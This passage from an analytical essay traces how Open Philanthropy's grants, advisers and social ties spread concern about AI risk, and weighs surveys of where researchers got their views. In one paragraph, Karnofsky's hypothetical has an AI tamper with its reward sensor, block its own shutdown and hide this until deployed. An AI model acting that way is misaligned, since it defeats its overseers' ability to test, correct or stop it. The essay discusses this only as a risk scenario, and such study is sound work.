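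Karnofsky's own objection also weakened as he learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and he came to think that this might make agents easier and quicker to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, produces systems that are hard to interpret, whereas the tool he had imagined had to show people its reasoning. In 2012 he had recognised both possibilities but thought them unlikely.

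He also doubted the tool idea because no AI researcher seemed to be using it against Bostrom. That is good evidence that the idea was not the unstated reason for researchers' silence, but much weaker evidence that it was wrong, since by his own account most of them had barely thought about the subject.

Karnofsky also lists some smaller influences: MIRI had become better run, he had come to respect the effective altruism community, and he was sharing a house with Beckstead, who had worked at FHI. He thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor, but he may have underestimated it.

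### The case in May 2016

By early 2015 Karnofsky thought the problem was real, but he wondered whether it still needed Open Philanthropy's money. Elon Musk had just given FLI $10 million for research grants. About 300 applicants then asked for roughly $100 million, and Open Philanthropy helped to fund the programme. *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* records an Open Philanthropy grant of $1.2 million in the area that year. Open Philanthropy also took on Daniel Dewey, initially on trial, to survey the field. In May 2016 Karnofsky argued for going further, using the funder's usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

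Karnofsky's case for the importance of AI risk started from "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance that it would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a chance of at least 1%. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat over the same period.

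Karnofsky thought such AI could cause a global catastrophe in two main ways. Terrorists or authoritarian rulers might misuse it, or it might cause a huge accident by pursuing a badly specified goal. His example of an accident began with a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A far more capable system, free to act outside the game, might tamper with the sensor that records its reward and then stop anyone from switching it off. It could pass every test beforehand, because it could tamper with the sensor only once it had enough ability and access to the real world. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough for a small chance to matter.

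He judged the cause neglected because little technical work was aimed at these risks and he knew of no other private funder on a similar scale now that Musk was concentrating on OpenAI. Tractability had long been his biggest doubt, since transformative AI might be more than a century away and early work on it could easily be wasted. But he now thought that researchers could usefully start on some technical problems, and that grants would at least increase the number of people who understood the subject.

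Without the 10% figure, Karnofsky wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area but a lower priority. The median answer in the best survey he could find, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, was a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2024. He gave it limited weight, because respondents had probably answered without much thought and might have been unusually keen on AI. He relied more on months of discussion with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt, who were drawing up a list of AI's main unsolved problems with three other early-career researchers. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's estimates pointed to 10% or more, so the figure that raised AI's priority came largely from the judgement of six people.

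Over a couple of months, Karnofsky's team asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, making a particular effort to find critics, and 25 took part. About three-quarters of the participants were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Most seemed generally supportive and only a couple were highly sceptical, but most had not spent much time on the question. A few well-known researchers who the team thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, which created a selection effect by leaving out people likely to object. Karnofsky reported the refusals and said the conversations had moved him only slightly.

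### The echo chamber

In the same document, Karnofsky worried that his advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his views too much, in what he called an "echo chamber". He had already explained in *Hits-based Giving* (2016) why he did not consider this fatal. A funder that hopes for a few enormous successes has to back ideas most people reject, and the people who understand such ideas best will often be friends who share them. If he had barred his friends and housemates from advising him, he would have lost some of the opinions he valued most.

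As safeguards, he said staff would disclose their connections, look hard for opposing views, try to understand the main issues themselves, ask how friendships might be distorting their judgement, and consult colleagues without such ties. These precautions are sensible, but they all depend on the staff whose judgement may be distorted to carry them out.

Karnofsky's reply is a good defence of making the grants. A project with a one in ten chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much on average as one that is certain to prevent 500, so a funder can reasonably back it while thinking that it will probably fail. But Karnofsky said plainly that he was placing a bet, and this defence gives outsiders no reason to treat his decision as a separate expert opinion that the risk is real.

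### How much came from MIRI and FHI?

| Part of the 2016 case | From MIRI, FHI or their staff | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Arguments by Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Russell's agreement; Steinhardt's writing |
| 10% within 20 years | Bostrom's survey; literature reviews by Muehlhauser, formerly of MIRI | Recent progress in deep learning; the technical advisers |
| Misuse | Little, as neither institute had focused on it | Amodei |
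| Researchers' views | FHI's part in the Puerto Rico conference | The 2014 interviews; the 25 conversations |
| Staff | Dewey and Beckstead | Karnofsky |

Open Philanthropy's reliance on earlier writers is clearest for loss of control. Its 2015 report on AI risk compares the arrival of smarter machines to humanity's rise over other species, and says that, as far as Open Philanthropy knew, this reasoning came from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The report also recommends *Superintelligence* as the most detailed statement of the danger. In a later write-up of a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that years of informal talks with the institute had contributed to its decision to investigate AI.

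Dewey, who led the work on AI, had worked for FHI and FLI and had been a research associate at MIRI. The technical advisers were less closely tied to these institutes. In 2015 Amodei worked at the Silicon Valley AI laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford. Yet Karnofsky called all three advisers close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and said they were not a representative sample of researchers. Amodei and Steinhardt had also joined him at a 2013 meeting on MIRI's strategy.

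Even the conference had links to the founding network. Tallinn, the MIRI donor, co-founded FLI, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Keynote Speaker* (2015) lists a keynote at the conference among the institute's activities.

The misuse argument and the evidence from deep learning could have reached the funder without MIRI or FHI, and might have justified some grants on their own. The fear of an AI that escapes control by pursuing the wrong goal came to Karnofsky from the founding writers, and he accepted it after years of looking for flaws in it. Because he began as a critic and worked through the argument himself, his agreement counts for more than a copied opinion. But he chose which objections to test, and he got much of his help from people who had learned the subject in the same circles.

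### What the funder thought of MIRI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, the largest grant MIRI had received until then (MIRI 2016). In an unusually blunt write-up of the grant, the funder said it had "strong reservations" about the research and had decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

Its staff had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, mostly about how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove. The three technical advisers and a fourth, Paul Christiano, reviewed the papers, as did seven outside computer science professors and one outside graduate student. One result was unpublished and got only an internal review. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The reviewers found most of the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, though one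 paper impressed its outside reviewer. Overall the output seemed comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work.

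The funder also thought MIRI put an unusually high probability on catastrophic accidents, and that it had too little experience of machine learning. It gave the money partly because it might be wrong about the research, and partly in recognition of what MIRI had done already. There was general agreement among the advisers and decision-makers that MIRI deserved some support for explaining the value alignment problem so early. They rejected much of MIRI's proposed solution and kept its statement of the problem. (The reservations did not last as a limit on funding: a renewal in 2017 was worth $3.75 million over three years.)

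Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The write-up suggests that he may have understood the problem better. He had also collaborated with MIRI, and the funder asked for newer papers partly to avoid a conflict of interest. In a small field, expertise is hard to separate from shared intellectual ancestry, because the people who know most about an idea have often worked with those who proposed it.

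### Does it matter that nobody had a rebuttal?

Karnofsky's change of mind depended heavily on finding that AI researchers had no strong answer to MIRI's argument. In 2012 he had given the argument less weight because he assumed they had one. When he learned otherwise, he was right to restore that weight. Giving the argument any more weight than that would require evidence that competent people had examined it and failed to find a flaw.

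A lack of objections is much weaker evidence for an argument when few researchers have studied it. The invented researchers in the earlier calculation reject two in three unsound arguments and one in three sound ones, so if one of them has studied the argument and doesn't reject it, the likelihood ratio is 2. If only one researcher in ten has studied it, and the other nine raise no objection whether or not it is sound, the chance of hearing no objection from a given researcher is 29 in 30 for a sound argument and 28 in 30 for an unsound one, a ratio of about 1.04. If all 25 researchers independently raised no objection, the combined ratio would be about 2.4, which would raise a 10% chance to 21%. This is only slightly more than the effect of one researcher who had studied the argument. If all 25 had studied it and independently raised no objection, the combined ratio would be over 33 million.

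The one-in-ten figure is made up, but Karnofsky did say that most of the people he spoke to had not engaged much with the question. A few others may have had well-developed objections and declined to share them. MIRI may have added to the silence, since the grant write-up reports that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some researchers reluctant to work on the subject for fear of being linked to the institute.

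Open Philanthropy's 2015 report makes a related mistake with the open letter. It finds reason for concern if the signatories sincerely supported research on loss of control, and also if they signed without thinking about it, because then qualified people were not examining the danger. But the answer to a question cannot make a risk more probable whichever way it turns out. If sincere support makes the risk more likely, learning that the support was careless has to make it less likely than it seemed before. The second half of the argument works better as a reason to fund research, because checking a possible danger is worth more when nobody competent is already doing it.

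Karnofsky mostly kept to this weaker claim. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he says that simple, logical arguments with surprising conclusions deserve serious attention until someone finds a flaw, which is advice about what to investigate. He also warned in May that a probability is not reasonably high just because no one can prove it is very low.

Another difficulty is that he could not name anyone who had clearly thought harder about the risk than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. People who find an argument unconvincing seldom spend ten years on it, so a funder who asked the best-informed people for advice would hear few objections.

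## How did money and institutions spread these ideas after 2016?

Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million to reduce AI risk in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, according to a dataset that one researcher compiled from public records. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's total by 2023 at $330 million and call it the field's main grant-maker.

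The sums have since grown much faster. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants. The capacity-building team, where Bergal works, gave over $150 million in 2025 to bring people into the field, mostly to work on AI. If the two budgets don't overlap, these teams gave almost as much in 2025 as the funder had given in all the years to 2023. The letter said AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some grant-makers would spend their time helping to start new organisations.

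Other counts are lower. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports more than $205 million since January 2024. Unpublished grants may explain part of the gap. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds up published grants but mentions others that its author cannot total.

### Berkeley, OpenAI and Georgetown

Most of the money in the best-documented early grants went to newer organisations, not to MIRI or FHI.

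| Awarded | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| March 2017 | FHI | $2.0 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million |
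| January 2021 | Russell's centre | $12.0 million over five years |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million over three years |

OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered it general support instead, and in return Karnofsky joined the board and oversaw safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership. It expected, among other benefits, to be better placed to "generally promote the ideas and goals that we prioritize within AI". It also hoped that other researchers would come to see work on AI risk as more legitimate.

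OpenAI's leaders already held some of those ideas. Open Philanthropy described them as "highly value-aligned", and two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the funder. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but OpenAI softened that position before the grant, so the money can't have caused the change.

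People in the field still argue about this grant. Campos and Schiff report that critics blame it for speeding up AI, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. If the defenders are right, the board seat probably mattered more than the $30 million.

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, received the largest grant. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services, and many of his founding staff came from government. CSET also had links to the founding network. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, and Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had worked for the funder. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it wanted policymakers to think about accidents and arms races as well as technological superiority.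 It also worried that CSET might encourage governments to regulate AI too early.

CSET says later grants took its funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Not all of this should be counted as money for spreading Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments, because CSET's reports cover technology and national security in general, and a reader can find them useful without believing that AI might escape human control.

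### Governments, companies and the funder's share

The same one-person dataset lists 79 grants and public programmes from 2005 to June 2026, worth about $764 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for $177 million (23%) and government bodies for about $339 million (44%). Among the government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the British research agency ARIA are well ahead of the rest. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

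Governments have clearly become major funders, but it is uncertain whether they overtook private donors in 2023, or at all. Some of the government figures are budgets announced for four or five years ahead, while most of the charitable figures are grants that donors have already made. Open Philanthropy's annual totals in the same dataset add up to $304.5 million, and the list of grants misses much of that. Most importantly, the compiler had no total for Coefficient Giving in 2025. The dataset records about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, and the two Coefficient Giving teams gave over $300 million in 2025 alone. Adding their grants would probably put private donors back ahead of governments.

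The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the second-largest private source in the dataset, at $144 million. Much of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, the early MIRI donor, so different funders did not always have different intellectual origins. The FTX Future Fund, which belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced plans to give about $160 million, but the dataset contains only $18.7 million in traceable AI safety grants from before the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

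AI companies employ many safety researchers, but the dataset leaves out their internal budgets, so it cannot show Coefficient Giving's share of all spending on AI safety. The companies also did not all come to the subject independently. Campos and Schiff write that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became its first investor. Amodei later left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

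### What happened to FHI and MIRI

Neither founding institute led the field by 2024. FHI closed that April, though not for lack of a willing donor. Open Philanthropy had supported it, for example with the grant described in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). According to FHI's farewell page, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts.

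MIRI changed its mission in January 2024, putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI.

By then, other people were leading the field. Campos and Schiff write that influence began to move from MIRI's circle to Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano in 2015 and 2016. These three expected AI to improve more gradually than MIRI did and thought the technical problems were easier to solve. They kept much of the older vocabulary, including "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a machine's readiness to let people correct it). The money therefore spread a milder version of the founding argument than MIRI's, and some of the money went to people who had rejected MIRI's research plans.

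### Persuasion, selection and retention

Most people in a field that depends on one funder will probably agree with that funder about what is important. Funded work may change people's minds, the funder may pick people who already agree, or grants may allow people who agree to stay when they would otherwise have taken other jobs.

The grant to Russell's centre shows how one payment can combine selection, retention and persuasion. Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly because he seemed more focused on the risks than any other mainstream academic of his seniority (selection). It hoped that researchers already working on safety could give the subject more time (retention). In Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, it also predicted that the centre would help curious researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps change careers (persuasion). The renewal in Good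 Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* paid for more student training. Open Philanthropy also spent $17,000 on publicity for Russell's book *Human Compatible*. These grants cannot have caused Russell's own concern, which came first, but they might have caused that of his later students.

How researchers came to agree affects how strongly their agreement supports the argument for AI risk. Suppose that 1,000 young researchers consider the argument and 100 accept it. If a funder hires 50 of those 100, the new field will be unanimous, although 900 of the original 1,000 rejected the argument. Now suppose that the funder instead hires 50 people at random, and 45 of them come to accept the argument while working in the field. The field looks almost the same, but most of the people who studied the subject closely were persuaded. That would be better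 evidence for the argument, as long as they were persuaded by reasons and not by their salaries or colleagues. In the first case, the researchers held their opinions before they received funding, so the money didn't shape those opinions, but it made them look more common than they are.

To tell the three apart, someone would have to ask applicants for their views before a funder decides, then follow both those it funds and those it narrowly rejects.

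| If the main effect is | Before the decision | Several years later |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Both groups are equally concerned | The funded group is more concerned |
| Selection | The funded group is already more concerned | The gap is about the same |
| Retention | Both groups are equally concerned | Both still are, but more of the funded group work on AI risk |

The available figures don't allow this comparison. The training programme MATS, for example, got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Any of the three effects could produce that 80% figure. Rejected applicants would make a useful comparison group, especially those who only just missed a place. FTX's grantees could also be useful to study, because they lost their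 funder for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If many of them left the field but still thought AI dangerous, that would suggest retention.

Individual cases give mixed evidence. Bergal describes a man called Aric who left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was "a big deal" but less convinced by theoretical alignment research. FHI turned down Ryan, another of her examples, but he stayed in the field and now helps run MATS. Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, spent most of his time there on global health and at first doubted that the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes that each year he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. The same organisation employed him throughout, so a new source of income does not explain his change of mind, though years among concerned colleagues might have contributed.

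### Two studies of the research community

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described the field as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and have joined effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk into a single community, whose members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Their paper opens with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, and Hobbhahn started in a similar way.

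Ahmed and colleagues explain well how a person could absorb the community's beliefs along with its research methods. But they describe the places where the community is most visible, and they deliberately did not examine parallel groups in depth. Their study therefore can't show what share of concerned researchers belong to the community, or whether other young fields with their own prizes and forums are any less close-knit.

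In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far safety researchers are separated from AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper.

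Co-authorship patterns show a real divide between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group were connected through five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. They take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone. Also, 51% of the authors they mapped had used terms from both fields, which doesn't fit well with a picture of two closed camps.

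Roytburg and Miller's study gives little evidence of where safety researchers got their ideas. They trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but only as background. The study maps co-authorship, which shows who works together, but a map of citations could show whose arguments researchers draw on. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the founding network's work appeared.

### Is the field insular, or did nobody else want to pay?

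Some critics think the money created the concern. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, argues that effective altruist donors built the field from the top down with about half a billion dollars. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. This funding is a reason not to treat every official who worries about AI as an independent voice. It doesn't show that the fellows changed anyone's mind, and by then officials could also have formed their views by trying ChatGPT.

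*Transformer* makes a more detailed case about insularity, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Its example is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR began inside an organisation founded by Christiano and hired people from Coefficient Giving and other groups linked to effective altruism. Christiano went on to lead safety work at the US government's AI standards centre, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. *Transformer* finds that people generally seem to handle such ties in good faith, but warns that friends who fund, employ and review one another can mistake a shared opinion for a well-tested one.

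This seems to have affected research. Transformer reports complaints from specialists in language processing that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability misguided and blamed Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Hendrycks is himself prominent in the AI risk field, so at least some of the criticism comes from within it. These complaints are about which projects get attention, and they don't show that the worry about AI risk is mistaken or that money produced it.

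The usual reply is that early funders paid for work that no one else would support. The Berkeley grant is good evidence for this. Russell already had about $2.1 million from three other sources, including the US defence research agency DARPA, but Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without much more. It knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial sum soon. *Transformer* partly agrees, noting that federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research and that the field worked almost alone for close to a decade.

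This is a good answer to the charge that the funder crowded out other views in 2016. It is weaker for 2025, when governments were also paying and Coefficient Giving could choose among far more applicants. It also explains why so many researchers shared a funder, but that doesn't make their opinions any more independent.

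## What do researchers say shaped their own views?

Four surveys of people in or near the field give partial evidence of where researchers got their views. Open Philanthropy ran two, users of the forums where much of the field's discussion takes place ran the third, and the organisers of a private summit ran the fourth.

| Date | Who answered | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2020 | 217 people, by invitation | What has most increased the good you expect to do? |
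| October 2022 | 91 volunteers from the EA Forum and LessWrong | Whom do you defer to on AI timelines? |
| 2023 | 329 people, found through various contacts | What were the four biggest influences on your career? |
| February 2026 | 59 people attending a summit | How likely is a catastrophe before 2100? |

None of the four was designed to trace where people's fear of AI came from. The two career surveys come closest, but a career and a belief can have different causes. A person may believe for years that AI is dangerous before a grant or a friend gets them to work on it. If then asked what shaped their career, they will reasonably name the grant or the friend.

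### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working to improve the long-run future, or who might go on to do so. Many worked on risks from AI, and others on engineered diseases or the growth of effective altruism. The funder asked advisers to recommend people whose careers they thought especially valuable and whose promise had mostly become clear since mid-2017. It invited 242 people, offering each $200, and 217 completed the form, which probably took about three hours. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey covered, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged as a possible source of bias.

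The respondents were not representative of AI researchers in general. Open Philanthropy found that 61% had studied at one of 15 leading universities, and that the respondents as a group were much more involved in effective altruism than people who took a general survey of the movement that year.

Respondents first named, without a list to choose from, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do compared with similar people. Later they rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups. An item earned ten points if it had helped a respondent "a lot", three if it had helped and one if it had helped slightly, and lost points on the same scale if it had hindered them.

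Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, lists seven influences that scored highly on several measures: the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. Three of the seven belong to the founding network. LessWrong scored slightly lower, but the survey counted Yudkowsky's own posts separately.

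An influence could rank high in this survey and still be unimportant to most respondents. According to Open Philanthropy, FHI came fifth among the organisations, people and writings that respondents named, though fewer than 16 of the 217 put it among their top four factors. About half of the unprompted answers, such as having a supportive family or having always been altruistic, had no clear link to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas. Respondents also reported bad feelings about some influences, more often about rationalist organisations and writings than about the others, even where the overall effect was strongly positive.

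Open Philanthropy also read each person's account of how they first came across effective altruism, rationalist writing or Bostrom's work on existential risk. The typical respondent was 20 at the time, and the typical year was 2015. Someone the respondent knew was involved in 36% of these first encounters, but no single person had introduced more than two respondents. About 4% first met the ideas in a class at school or university, and fewer did so through Bostrom's work. Yet his writing ranked among the strongest influences overall, so many people seem to have reached it through something else. A few started with *Wait But Why*, a popular blog with a post on superintelligence that drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil. Someone who first learned Bostrom's argument there would be counted under the blog rather than under Bostrom.

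Thirteen people (6%) described finding two of these clusters of ideas separately. Some had come across LessWrong and GiveWell and learned only later that the two were connected. Open Philanthropy thinks the true share is much higher, because it never asked about this directly. But even a much higher share would not show that people came to worry about AI risk independently. A person can follow GiveWell's advice on charities for years without hearing an argument about AI, so someone who found both GiveWell and LessWrong may have heard that argument from only one of them. Someone who found both Bostrom and Yudkowsky did hear it from two writers, but the two had been reading each other's drafts for years.

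The groups that introduced people to the subject were also few. Rose reports that student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of the credit that respondents gave to effective altruism groups. Members of the same group often read the same books and argue with the same people, so their later agreement may have more common causes than a list of books would show.

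Rose also warns that the survey covers mainly success stories, so it doesn't show how often the arguments persuade people who read them.

### Small credit to the founders, large credit to the groups

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the results of the 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies. The survey asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, again without prompting.

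| Influence | People who listed it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |

Respondents mentioned Yudkowsky more than twice as often as the next writer, William MacAskill, the philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, who got 17 mentions. But nearly nine in ten respondents did not list Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, LessWrong and FHI got 70 mentions between them. Some people may have listed more than one, so between 11% and 21% of respondents credited at least one of the four. MIRI is not among the common answers.

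By contrast, 60% of respondents listed a programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding. This figure may be inflated, because the team was measuring the effect of its own grants, respondents knew who was asking, and the team had found some of them through the organisations whose influence it wanted to assess. Bergal mentions all these problems and says that the team tries to correct for them when it uses the data itself. The figure is also high because the team funded many of the best-known programmes, so anyone who named a programme was quite likely to name one of its grantees.

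80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* has since used this result, which it cites as a figure of over 60%, to argue for more fieldbuilding. It claims that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment. 80,000 Hours is itself one of the organisations that respondents credited most often. The claim may be right, but the survey had no comparison group with which to test it.

The founders could have had a large indirect influence even though they receive a small share of the direct credit. People tend to name whoever taught them, so those who take a university group's course on AI risk that draws on Bostrom and Yudkowsky are likely to credit the group in the survey. If 38 of the 82 people who listed a university group, slightly under half, had learned the founders' arguments there, they would outnumber the people who credited Yudkowsky's writing.

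Nobody knows the real number. Some groups mostly discussed global poverty or career choice, and members may have already been worried about AI when they joined. So the survey fits two histories. The founders may have persuaded a few organisers, who then taught everyone else, or the groups may mostly have given company, confidence and job leads to people who would have worried anyway. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to know what the groups taught and what members believed when they joined.

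### Whom do forum users trust on timelines?

The October 2022 survey asked directly about deference on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some high level of ability, usually the ability to do most human work. Its organisers suspected that far more people were quoting forecasts than making them. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raised the worry that people might be treating one another's forecasts as independent when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people.

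Anyone on the two forums could answer, and 91 people did. They named the people or sources they deferred to most, second most and third most. The two most common answers were "myself" (the respondent's own reasoning) and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecast based on comparisons between computers and brains. Both came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next four were Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had suggested running the survey. The results were much the same when the organisers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

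Cotra and Karnofsky worked for Open Philanthropy and Christiano had advised it, so people connected to the funder had become a more important source than Yudkowsky, at least among these volunteers. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions, so their forecasts should not count as three separate opinions.

The popularity of "myself" is encouraging but hard to interpret. Forum users admire people who think for themselves, so they had a reason to give that answer, and people with their own forecasts may have been keener to respond. The organisers also let respondents decide how much work makes an opinion their own. One forum user said afterwards that they might have claimed an independent view when they really had intuitions picked up from the people around them. They still felt influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates,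 even where they doubted the methods behind them.

People can defer to someone without noticing it when that person gives technical reasons. If a trusted friend says that AI is ten years away and gives three technical reasons, a listener may feel persuaded by the reasons. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggested that the listener may be using them as an excuse to trust the friend. The friend has also chosen which reasons to pass on, and may never have heard the best replies to them.

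Another commenter on the same post remembered tracing such a chain to its source. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon pass a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that intelligent people they trusted were saying so. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. All of these opinions had come from one person, and AI did pass the milestone about a year later.

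Some safety researchers think their own field is too insular and has too little independent thought. These were among the common answers when an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 safety experts, between March 2023 and February 2024, what mistakes their community had made. The interviewer looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but nobody from MIRI, which several of the 17 criticised, was available.

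### The 2026 summit and its critics

The February 2026 survey had no question about where respondents' opinions came from, but it shows how much a closely connected group can still disagree. The respondents were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

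These 59 people gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Whatever they had read in common had not led them all to the same estimate.

Some of that spread comes from the question's wording. One respondent thought extinction was less than 10% likely but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given very different answers.

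Selection also affected the lower end of the range. Nobody gave a figure below 5%, but a researcher who put the risk at one in a thousand would be unlikely to attend a summit on preventing it or be invited to one.

A critic on the EA Forum thought the problem went further. The critic said the organisers had invited people who partly shared one cluster of views, given them memos by some of its most central members, then polled them and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The critic also mentioned that the memos had promoted the danger of people using AI to seize power as a priority, and 73% of survey respondents wanted more resources for that problem.

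An organiser replied that it was fair for an event about existential risk to select people who cared about it. The organisers picked out some memos at the start but soon began ordering them by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda. The organiser also said that they ran the survey partly because of disagreements within the community, and that the main lesson was how widely the leaders' views varied.

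The reply deals fairly well with the reading list, although the organiser was unsure exactly when people had answered. In any case, memos about human power grabs would be more likely to change people's spending priorities than their estimates of extinction, so this objection applies less to the 25% figure. The reply is weaker on the invitations. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, Anthropic, and people who study social and political risks from AI each had a different outlook. One attendee thought that about half of these five groups were reasonably well represented. A more balanced invitation list might have widened the range further, or moved the median in either direction.

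### Eight personal accounts

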